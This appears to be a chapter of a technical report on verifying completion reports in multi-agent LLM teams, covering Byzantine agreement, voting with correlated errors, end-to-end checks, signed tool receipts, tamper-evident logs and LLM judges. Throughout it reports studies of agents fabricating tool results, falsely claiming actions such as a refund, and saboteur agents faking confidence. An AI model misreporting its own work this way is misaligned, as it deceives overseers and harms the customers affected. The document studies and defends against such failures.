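A large team is likely to produce at least one false report even if each agent is fairly reliable. If a share *r* of completion reports is false and the errors are independent, the chance that *n* reports include at least one false one is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At the simulated shop's rate of 12%, the chance for five subtasks is the 47% already mentioned. If a check catches half of the false reports and the agents then do the missing work, the share falls to 6% and the chance to 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%.

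| Reports | 12% false | 6% false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 6% |
| 3 | 32% | 17% |
| 5 | 47% | 27% |
| 10 | 72% | 46% |
| 20 | 92% | 71% |

To bring the chance of at least one false report among five down to 5%, a check would need to catch about eleven of every twelve false reports, which would leave about 1% of reports false.

These are the chances of receiving a false report, and a false report doesn't always make the task fail. The orchestrator may never use it, or a later step may expose it. If only half of the false reports influenced what the team did next, the chance of any harm from five reports would again be about 27%.

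The order of the work also matters. If the five subtasks run in parallel, a false report affects nothing until the orchestrator combines the results. If each subtask builds on the one before, a false report about the first means the other four depend on work that doesn't exist. If 12% of reports are false, about one of the five subtasks in such a sequence will, on average, depend on missing work. The later agents are then more likely to fail, so the share of false reports would rise above 12% along the sequence.

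The weakest assumption here is that the agents' errors are independent. Agents on the same team often run the same model, use the same tools and read the same summaries. If each of five agents has a 12% chance of making a false report, the chance of at least one false report is 47% when their errors are independent. If their errors always coincided, that chance would fall to 12%, but all five reports would be false together. The average number of false reports is 0.6 in both cases. Coinciding errors would be harder for an orchestrator to notice by comparing the reports, because they would all agree.

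## Can voting and agreement protocols contain a false report?

An orchestrator that asks several agents and believes the majority is using one of the oldest methods in reliable computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the standard form, in which several processors compute the same result and the system takes the majority of their outputs, so one broken processor does no harm. This works only if all the healthy processors start from the same input. An input usually comes from a single component, such as a radar, and a broken radar may send different readings to different processors. Even healthy processors would then disagree. The Byzantine generals problem is how to make them all use the same value.

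### Two conditions and four generals

In the Byzantine generals problem, several generals have surrounded a city and need a common plan, but they can communicate only by messenger. Every message arrives and the receiver knows who sent it, but some of the generals may be traitors who send whatever they like. This differs from the two generals puzzle, where both generals are honest but the enemy may capture the messengers. "Traitor" is a metaphor for a faulty participant, and Blanton's lecture slides *Byzantine Agreement* (2026) list a bad bit in memory and a program bug among the possible causes.

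Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to one general, the commander, who sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- Agreement: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- Validity: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

If each general takes a turn as commander and announces his own opinion this way, all the loyal generals end up with the same list of opinions and can follow the majority.

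With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose a loyal commander sends "attack" to both lieutenants, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander ordered "retreat". Validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who truthfully passes on "retreat". Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages as before, so he has to attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey the commander's "retreat" whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. The two loyal lieutenants act differently, which violates agreement.

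A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he holds. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and one false copy. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three orders and reach the same result. If there is no majority, they all retreat by default.

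In general, coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. If a protocol could handle *f* traitors among 3*f* generals, three generals could run it by each playing the parts of a third of them. A single traitor would control at most *f* parts, so the three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. A group of seven can tolerate two traitors. Lamport and colleagues show that settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, does not lower the minimum.

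The protocol also requires orders to pass through chains of up to *f* + 1 messages, and the total number of messages grows steeply with *f*. A general must be able to tell when a message is not coming, which requires a known limit on how long a message can take. As with timeouts, this limit is hard to set for agents.

### What signatures change

Lamport and colleagues call an ordinary message "oral", because a lieutenant can misquote what the commander told him. The problem becomes easier if the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed. Lieutenant 2 can then no longer invent an order from a loyal commander. If the commander sends a signed "attack" to one lieutenant and a signed "retreat" to the other, the lieutenants exchange these orders and both see from the signatures that he is a traitor. Because they now hold the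 same set of orders, they can apply the same rule to it and act together. With signatures, a protocol exists for any number of traitors.

Many agent teams can get the same protection without cryptography. If one harness carries all the messages and delivers each one unchanged to every agent, no agent can tell its colleagues different things in the same message or misquote what another agent wrote. This depends on the harness being correct, but relying on the harness is usually safer than relying on the model. A team spread across several organisations has no common harness and would need cryptographic signatures.

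A signature or a shared record also helps when an honest agent contradicts itself. The refund agent might tell the orchestrator "refunded" and, after its next compaction, tell a bookkeeping agent "not refunded yet". Two conflicting signed statements are good evidence that something is wrong, and the harness could then query the payment service. But if the agent gives everyone the same false account, there is no conflict to detect, and its signature shows only that it sent the report and that nobody changed it on the way.

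### Agreeing on a falsehood

Suppose the refund agent is the commander, and the orchestrator, the mail agent and the bookkeeping agent are its lieutenants. With four parties and one faulty member, the team satisfies the 3*f* + 1 bound. The refund agent has sent no money but reports "refunded" to all three lieutenants. They exchange the reports they received, find that all three copies match, and count the refund as done. This meets the agreement condition, and the validity condition doesn't apply because it covers only a loyal commander. The protocol therefore meets the guarantees Lamport and colleagues give for it, even though the customer hasn't received her 40 dollars.

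The protocol would have helped if the refund agent had equivocated, for example by reporting "refunded" to the orchestrator, "not refunded" to the bookkeeping agent and nothing to the mail agent. The three would then have found no majority and used their default, which the designers could set to "outcome unknown" to prompt a lookup. But when the agent makes the same false report to everyone (a symmetric fault in intermediate fault models), the team ends up believing what it would have believed without any protocol.

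Lamport and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the generals problem can only ensure that every processor uses the same value. For an important input they recommend several separate devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system. The generals' vote also relies on separate observations. Each general has observed the enemy himself, so a few traitors can swing the decision only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. In the refund team, only one agent was in a position to observe what happened.

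### Which questions a team can vote on

Several radars can watch the same sky without changing it. Agents can vote in a useful way under similar circumstances, when each of them can work out the answer separately and doing so has no side effects:

| Question | Can several agents answer separately? | What a vote adds |
|---|---|---|
| What is 5% of 480 dollars? | Yes | Catches a slip by one agent |
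| Does this program pass its tests? | Yes, if each agent runs them on its own copy | Catches a misread result or a test run that never happened |
| Does the payment service list a refund for this order? | Yes, if each agent looks it up | Catches a misread or invented lookup |
| Did you send the payment? | No, because only the refund agent acted | Nothing, because the others can only repeat its report |

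A team can't get more evidence about the payment by having other agents repeat it. If three agents each issued the refund so that the orchestrator could compare their reports, the customer might receive 120 dollars instead of 40.

The orchestrator can ask the agents what the payment service's records show instead of asking them about the payment itself. Most of the benefit then comes from checking the records, and the vote only protects the team from an agent that misreads them.

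### Can language models reach agreement by talking?

The protocols of 1982 are fixed procedures that a program carries out exactly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests language models that have to reach agreement through conversation. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, all agents propose a number with a short justification, receive everyone else's proposals, and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent benefits more from one number than from another.

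In 600 games without a saboteur, the agents succeeded only 41.6% of the time. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. A prompt that mentioned the possibility of saboteurs lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one made agreement much rarer. The saboteurs could not equivocate, since each had to send the same message to everyone. They rarely steered the group to an invalid number, and most failed games ran out of time. The stopping rule probably contributed to these timeouts, because with four saboteurs among twelve agents, a two-thirds vote needs all eight honest agents.

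Both models are small, and the gap between them suggests that stronger ones would do better. Ordinary software could also finish the version without saboteurs in one round by having every agent take the smallest number it received. The experiment is therefore a good argument for running agreement protocols in the harness instead of leaving agents to improvise them. It is less relevant to false reports, because any honest agent's starting number is a correct answer in this game, so there is no fact to be wrong about.

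### How a team can tolerate six faulty agents out of seven

The classical bound allows two faulty members in a group of seven. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report good results with six faulty members (85.7%). The difference comes mainly from what they count as faulty.

In their first experiment, Zheng and colleagues had seven agents answer questions and exchange their answers. The one honest agent ran GPT-4o-mini. The six "Byzantine" agents ran GPT-3.5-turbo with the same prompt and no instructions to lie or disrupt. For each type of task, they selected ten questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one tended to get wrong. On the maths questions, in a fully connected team, 62.9% of the individual answers were right before any discussion, so the "Byzantine" agents must have been right more than half the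 time even if GPT-4o-mini never made a mistake. After discussion, 81.4% were right, and the team's answer was right on nine of the ten questions.

Their protocol, called CP-WBFT, then weights answers by confidence. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the team chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only in a tie. Zheng and colleagues measured confidence in two ways:

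- They asked the model for a number between 0 and 1. With six weaker agents out of seven, the team got 9 or 10 of the maths questions right, depending on how the agents were connected. On a set of harmless questions that can sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, it got only 2 to 4 out of 10.
- They trained a probe on the model's internal states to predict whether an answer was correct. The stronger agent ran LLaMA 3.1 and the six others LLaMA 3. The team got all ten questions right on each task, however the agents were connected.

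The second result is the source of the 85.7% claim, and it doesn't conflict with the bound. Lamport and colleagues proved that no protocol is guaranteed to work in a group that is too small, because some behaviour by the traitors will defeat it. A protocol can still succeed against a particular kind of faulty agent, especially a mild one. These six agents are weaker models that have poor judgement but follow the rules and report their confidence honestly.

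The tasks also differ. A lieutenant cannot work out which order the commander sent, so he depends entirely on what others tell him. An agent can assess the answer to a maths problem from its content, and the probe in effect picked out the one agent that was likely to be right. With a good enough judge of answers, one correct agent among a hundred would be enough. That judge would have little evidence to use in the refund team, because a false report of "refunded" can be worded exactly like a true one.

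### What happens when the faulty agents lie about their confidence

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested Zheng and colleagues' protocol against an agent that always claims a confidence of 1.0. They also designed an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which no agent's opinion of itself counts:

1. Every agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
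2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores each one itself. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently first and then judge the proposed answer.
3. It looks at the answers that scored lower than its own and discards the worst of them, up to a fixed number *F*.
4. It reconsiders its answer in the light of those that remain, and the process repeats for six rounds.

The agents also need enough connections. Lee and colleagues give a network condition that ensures an agent still hears from at least one neighbour after discarding *F* answers, and that the team doesn't split into isolated groups.

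Most of their teams had four agents with a strong model, two with a weak one and one adversary that sent irrelevant answers. In the last test below, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries. The figures are for fully connected teams:

| Test | Agents right at the start | Right at the end, CP-WBFT | Right at the end, Self-Anchored | Majority right, CP-WBFT | Majority right, Self-Anchored |
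|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo) | about 53% | 42.3% | 54.1% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions (GPT-5 and GPT-4o) | about 69% | 14.3% | 69.5% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 (two small Qwen3 models) | about 62% | 0% | 58.6% | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 57.1% | 5.7% | 53.3% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

One falsely confident agent was enough to turn a team from mostly right to always wrong. Confidence is also a self-report, and CP-WBFT gives it a lot of influence. An agent that misremembers its own actions could do similar damage without intending to deceive, since it may be just as confident that it made a payment when it had not.

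Self-Anchored Consensus holds up much better, but mostly by preserving the correct answers the strong agents already had. On the MATH problems, a strong agent working alone was right about 81% of the time, compared with 80% for the team's majority. On HMMT-25, all four GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the team of seven started with the right answer to every problem, so a plain majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. Six rounds of discussion brought this down to 93.3%. With seven agents and six rounds, the method also needs 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for the plain vote. It did improve accuracy on the full MATH-500 set with small open models, where the strong agents went from 68% to 72% and the majority reached 74.4%.

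The adversaries replayed answers that a weak model had given to unrelated questions. Such answers are probably easier to reject than plausible mistakes. Lee and colleagues also note that an overconfident agent may discard its neighbours' correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

Another weak point in many agreement systems is the leader, the agent that proposes an answer for the others to accept or reject. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), by Jo and Park, points out that several faulty leaders in a row cause long delays, and that a group may accept a leader's mediocre answer when another member had a better one. Their design has no leader and relies on agents that score the answers. Lee and colleagues say this design is fragile when those scores vary widely.

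Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that every question has a correct answer against which responses can be classified, and their study leaves out tool use. This limits how well their results apply to false reports. If an agent scored a report of "refunded" without access to the payment service, the score would reflect only how believable the report looked.

### When the voters make the same mistake

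Voting also depends on the voters making different mistakes. The classic test of this assumption comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that its cost mostly confined it to safety-critical systems. Language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and people have started experimenting with the method again.

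Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested 27 versions of a program, each written independently from the same specification. According to Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, each version went through a million automated tests. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independent errors would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had set. A likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so programmers working separately make mistakes on the same ones. Supporters of multiversion programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

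A small calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question. In 5% of cases, something misleads all three. In the other 95%, each voter errs independently 5% of the time.

- One voter is wrong with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, or about 9.8%.
- When nothing misleads them all, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725.
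- The majority is therefore wrong with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00725 = 0.0569, or about 5.7%.
- If each voter were wrong 9.75% of the time but all errors were independent, the majority would be wrong with probability 3 × 0.0975² × 0.9025 + 0.0975³ = 0.0267, or about 2.7%.

More voters hardly help once the remaining errors are shared:

| Voters | Majority wrong, errors partly shared | Majority wrong, errors independent |
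|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 0.8% |

The first column never falls below 5%, however many voters the team adds. Shared errors also make unanimity misleading. A unanimous verdict from the three voters would be wrong about once in 800 cases if their errors were independent, but with the partly shared errors it is wrong 5.8% of the time, which is no better than a majority verdict in general. An orchestrator that skips further checks whenever its agents all agree would skip them in most of the cases where the team is wrong.

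The experiments on language models show some signs of shared errors, though they were not designed to measure them. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with the probe, all six copies of LLaMA 3 answered every question wrong. In a larger version with 15 agents, so did all fourteen copies. This is an extreme case, because the researchers picked the questions to separate the two models and ran the models with very little randomness and a fixed seed. Still, it shows that fourteen runs of the same model under those settings amount to a single opinion.

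Lee and colleagues' commonsense test is a less contrived example. At the start, the GPT-5 agents were right about 83% of the time and the GPT-4o agents about 75%. If these six honest agents had made errors independently, a majority of them would have been right on about 91% of the questions. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, the honest majority was right on 83.3%, no better than one GPT-5 agent at the start. This is only weak evidence that their initial errors were correlated, because the test had just 30 questions and discussion can itself make agents converge on the same mistake.

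Designers can try to reduce shared errors by using different models, prompts or tools for each voter. Knight and Leveson's result gives reason to doubt that this is enough, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that nobody can establish independence by experiment for software that must almost never fail. Shared errors are easier to measure in agent teams because agents err so often. If voters err together 5% of the time, a few hundred tasks with known answers would produce enough joint errors to estimate the rate.

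In the refund example, if three voters have read only the refund agent's message and it is false, all of them will be wrong, even if they run different models.

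## What can check an agent's account of its own actions?

To find out whether the customer has received her 40-dollar refund, the orchestrator needs evidence from a source other than the refund agent. That source could be the payment service's accounts, the harness log, signed receipts for tool calls, labels on stored statements, or another agent's judgement. These sources depend on the refund agent to different degrees, and checking the most independent one is also the oldest approach.

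### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may return damaged data, a program may make a mistake while copying, the network may lose a packet, or either machine may crash. Engineers could reinforce every one of these steps. The paper describes a cheaper approach, which checks the result at the end:

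1. A stores a checksum together with the file.
2. B writes the file to its disk, reads it back from the disk and calculates the checksum again.
3. B sends this value to A, which compares it with the original.
4. If the two match, the program declares the transfer complete. Otherwise it starts again.

B reads the file back from disk, so the check covers the stored copy as well as the data that arrived. A more reliable network makes retries rarer, but the program still needs the final check because the network can't protect the file from a faulty disk.

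A network at MIT verified a checksum each time a packet travelled from one gateway (a machine that links two networks) to the next, but it did not protect the data while it was inside a gateway. Because of the checksum, programmers assumed that transfers were safe. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

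Saltzer and colleagues also discuss the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which sent an acknowledgement to the sender when a message reached the target computer. This was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the target had acted on the message. According to the paper, only the target application can acknowledge that, with "I did it" or "I didn't".

In a refund, this acknowledgement should come from the payment service, because that is the application that moves the money. A refund agent's "refunded" looks the same, but the agent sits between the payment service and the orchestrator, as the gateway sat between two computers, and it can corrupt the information it passes on.

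### Reading the environment state

In an agent team, the equivalent of the file check is to look up the refund in the payment service after the refund agent reports. This works best if ordinary software in the harness does the lookup and compares the recipient and amount with the orchestrator's original request. If the harness only checked that the transaction number in the agent's report existed, a refund to the wrong customer would pass.

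Looking up the account records catches false reports about where the money is. This takes one extra call per claim, and the harness needs permission to read the accounts. Defining the correct final state for each kind of task is usually more work, and a person has to do it. A file has a checksum and a refund has an order number and an amount, but "improve the wording of this contract" has no value to compare with. After a failed check, a program can safely copy a file again, but a retried refund must reuse the first attempt's idempotency key so that the customer isn't refunded twice.

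Some actions leave no trace in the environment. If an agent reports that it read all 40 pages of a contract, no database records whether it did. A lookup can also find something that the agent planted there, like the documents that Guo and colleagues' agents made up. And the outcome of an action may not be known yet. A payment service might list a transfer as pending for a day, which neither confirms nor contradicts the agent's report.

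### What "completed" means in the agent protocols

An orchestrator that can't read the environment has to rely on status messages. Two open standards define such messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers hand work to one another.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension for long-running tasks, the orchestrator repeatedly checks a task until it ends. According to the MCP overview, the server (the program that provides the tool) then returns the status "completed" with the result. But the tool may still have failed. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that a task moves to "failed" after a protocol error, whereas a tool call that returns its own error still counts as "completed". An earlier rule, preserved in MCP's C# documentation, classed such calls as "failed".

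The new rule separates whether a tool call finished from whether the action succeeded, but careless software can confuse the two. If the payment service refuses a refund and the tool reports the refusal properly, the status is "completed" and the error is in the result. A harness that reads only the status would record the refund as done. The status now shows only that the exchange finished, much like the ARPANET's acknowledgement.

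In A2A, the agent that does the work reports the task's status to the orchestrator. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for such tasks, defines "completed" simply as finished. Google Cloud describes a status object with three fields (state, message and timestamp), of which only the state is mandatory. A task can also carry artifacts, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as what the task produced. If the task is to write a program or a report, the artifact is the work itself and the receiver can inspect it, but for a refund the artifact would probably be another text from the refund agent.

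The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a protocol for agents that are "potentially opaque" to each other and cooperate without access to one another's internals. This suits companies that don't want to expose their systems, but it means that a "completed" status is the agent's own report in a standard format.

### Building the report from the harness log

Inside one organisation, the harness can write the status report. After the refund agent finishes, software searches the log and fills in whether the agent called the payment service, what the service returned, the recipient and the amount. The model may add a comment, but it can't change those fields. The harness already keeps the log, so this takes almost no extra work, and it catches invented calls, invented results and checks that never ran.

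A report based on the log repeats any error in the log, such as a tool's false "ok". It also misses any action the harness didn't record. When an agent runs a script, for example, the harness may log the command and its printed output but not everything the script changed.

The harness can also compare the agent's final answer with what its tools returned. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this with agents working on real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. There were 30 tasks with known answers and another possible route to each answer when a tool failed. Their software made a chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Four agents went through 2,100 such runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the correct one:

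| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku recovered from failures almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated values more than three times as often, so a model that recovers well won't necessarily be honest when it fails. Fabricated values here include any wrong or unsupported value stated as fact.

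Fabrication was most common when a tool returned only part of the data without an error. It occurred in 38.3% of runs with this fault, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied permission and 6.1% when a database was locked. In one run, an agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the true figure was 48,750. The 38.3% is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, there was nothing to cut off and the agent received normal data.

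Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that an agent accepts faulty data at first contact and builds on it. In 554 of 609 runs with truncated or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once. To separate the effect of the content from that of the fault type, they also changed only the text the tool returned at the same point in the task. The agent fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a plain refusal. This fits Sethi and colleagues' finding that failures without an error status do the most harm. The claim that the fault matters more than the model has weaker support, since the type of fault explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%.

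They then added a monitor. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, watches the run once an error has appeared and can send advice. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor goes through up to four checks, of which the first three are ordinary code:

- If the answer contains a total, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved.
- Code extracts the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool result.
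- If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate it.
- A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

An objection doesn't block the answer. The agent gets a correction and can revise once. The table compares the monitor with two changes to the agent's prompt:

| Setup | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated with partial data |
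|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Agent acts without writing out its reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Prompt tells the agent never to invent a value | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor without the language-model check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The share of stated answers that are false is the useful figure for an orchestrator. Without the monitor, about 28% of stated answers were fabricated (17.3 of 62.9). With it, about 16% were (10.8 of 67.1). This is a real gain, but the test included only runs with a planned fault. No setup tested the stronger model's advice without the checks, so the advice may account for much of the gain. The monitor also makes an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps.

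Most of the fabrications from partial data got through. No error appears in such runs, so the monitor did not act in 224 of 324 cases. The false revenue total would also pass the recalculation, because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. Counting the rows in the database would expose it, but that checks the environment rather than the log. The rule about values also lets through an answer with several invented numbers if it contains one genuine number. Kaynar and colleagues graded answers to questions, whereas a report of an action may consist only of the word "refunded", which contains no value to look for.

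### Signed receipts for tool calls

If a report has to travel to an orchestrator that can't read the log, the harness can send a receipt with it. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that works this way:

1. The model requests a tool call and the harness runs it.
2. The harness writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, key facts such as senders or prices, and the time.
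3. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives.
4. The model writes its answer and attaches a receipt's identifier to each factual claim.
5. Software looks up each identifier, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the receipt.

A model that invents a call can't produce a valid receipt for it. But the receipt's signature is a keyed hash, so anyone who can verify it can also forge it. Two companies that don't trust each other would need signatures with separate keys for signing and checking.

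Basu tested the system on 1,800 synthetic answers in four languages, 1,200 of them with a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented web sources. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six equally common error types average 87%. Basu also doesn't explain why the system missed any invented calls, since looking up a call's receipt should always show when none exists. Basu acknowledges that planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

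A receipt proves that a call took place with a certain input and output, but not that it was the right call. A refund to the wrong customer still produces a valid receipt, and so does a call to a tool that returns false data. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims in the most trusted category were wrong, mostly because a tool had returned false data.

A model could also attach a genuine receipt to the wrong claim, for example by using the receipt for yesterday's $40 refund in today's report. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed receipts to prevent this. Each receipt ties together the exact words of the claim, where they appear in the answer, the passage in the source, the version of the source and a hash of the whole run up to that point. Changing any of these makes the receipt invalid. In tests, the checks caught 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. A citation plus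 a separate log caught only 18% of claims moved from one place to another, and adding a shared run number raised that to 23%.

Hu and colleagues distinguish whether a receipt is intact from whether the source supports the claim. In one test, their software rejected all 144 receipts with damaged contents and accepted all 16 with an unsupported claim that shared enough words with the source. A stricter rule, which also compares numbers and names and checks for contradictions, still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a separate test, and 9.4% when the errors were of an unfamiliar kind.

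Creating and checking a receipt takes less than a millisecond, while rerunning the work to confirm it takes about 17 seconds. Receipts are reliable only if the software records the run accurately, because the hash is computed only after the agent has answered.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A team that spans several organisations can't make that assumption, since each organisation runs its own harness and could edit its own log. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, solved this for ordinary distributed systems:

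- Each node numbers its log entries, and the hash of every entry includes the hash of the one before. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later hash.
- A node signs its latest hash and sends it with each message. If it later produces a different log, the receiver can prove that it tampered with the record.
- A node can log a received message only together with the sender's signature, so it can't invent a message that it never got.
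- Other nodes, called witnesses, regularly fetch the log, feed the recorded inputs into a correct copy of the node's software and compare the outputs with the recorded ones.

The witnesses compare all the signed hashes, so they also catch a node that keeps different logs for different peers.

The rule about received messages would be especially useful for agents, because if the payment service signed its replies, no harness could record a confirmation that the service never sent. But a shop can rarely require a payment company to sign its replies.

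Replay transfers less well, since language models aren't deterministic. Witnesses could treat the model's text as a recorded input and replay only the harness. This would confirm that the harness ran the calls the model requested and passed on the results unchanged, but not that the model's report was true. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, using the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The station's log is in order, and only another station or a satellite image would expose the error.

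Witnesses also add message traffic. If the system has to catch every instance of misbehaviour, the traffic grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits the system to hundreds of nodes. Accepting a small chance of missing an instance reduces the traffic enough for much larger systems. But witnesses find a fault only after it has happened, and Haeberlen and colleagues warn that this isn't enough where the effects are irreversible, such as when a cash machine dispenses money.

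### Labels on stored claims

Receipts help only while they stay attached to the claim, so each stored statement needs a provenance label. Three labels would be enough for the shop: "tool result", with the receipt's identifier, "reported by another agent", with the message's identifier, and "inferred". The support agent could then trace the closed order, the confirmation email and the ticked task to one message from the refund agent, and see that no tool result supports any of them.

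How well labels work as a check depends largely on who writes them. In NabaOS, the model labels its own claims as tool output, inference, outside source and so on. Between 85% and 92% of answers included the labels, depending on the model, and the software treats answers without them as unsupported. NabaOS caught 82.3% of inferences that an answer presented as fact. Basu points out that a model could defeat much of this check by labelling everything as tool output. A mistaken model could do the same unintentionally.

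*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before anything enters the record. Its agent works from a structured description of the world that gives the source, confidence level and any supporting evidence for every statement about an object. After each action, the agent drafts an update to this description. The draft may contain the agent's own errors, so a component called the Belief Sentinel checks it for internal contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for conflicts with the agent's observations. The agent then revises the draft and saves it.

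Luo and colleagues report better overall results than the strongest competing method on four benchmarks with each of three models, and worse performance when they removed the validation. But the agent still decides what goes in its own record, since it weighs the objections and writes the revision. A harness can do better for the simplest label, "tool result". It can track which text came from a tool, so it can attach the label itself and keep it off all other text.

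Labels take little storage, but they must remain intact through every compaction, and a model that writes summaries may drop or misplace them. They also record only where a statement came from, not whether it is true. Min and Chen's pruning of summaries has the same limit.

### A second agent as judge

The most popular check is to have a second language model read the record of the run and decide whether the agent did its job. This requires no access to the environment and no task-specific code, and the model can assess things a program can't, such as whether a summary is fair. But this check is also the least independent, because the model's evidence is mostly text that the first agent produced or selected.

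Advani used AUROC to measure how well such judges recognise false success in the customer-service runs. If a judge scores each run by how likely it is to have failed, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

Five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) read about 300 runs under five different prompts. One prompt removed the agent's closing message, another asked for a checklist, and another left only the user's requests and the tool results. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, scored 0.640. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, which the agent hadn't seen. This helped somewhat, but not nearly enough: the best of the three scored 0.632, up from 0.576 with the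 plain prompt.

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated failed runs that ended with a confident claim 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than failed runs that ended by admitting failure. All five judges are older models, so stronger ones may do better. Wang and colleagues found that agents seldom act on contrary evidence they already have, which suggests that reading the record is not the main difficulty.

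Simple text classifiers did better, reaching an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer-service runs of tasks not used in training. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to rare ones and learn which combinations go with false success. Since the labels came partly from the wording of the closing message, the classifier might only have learned the labelling rules. Advani tested for this by hiding that message, and the score barely changed.

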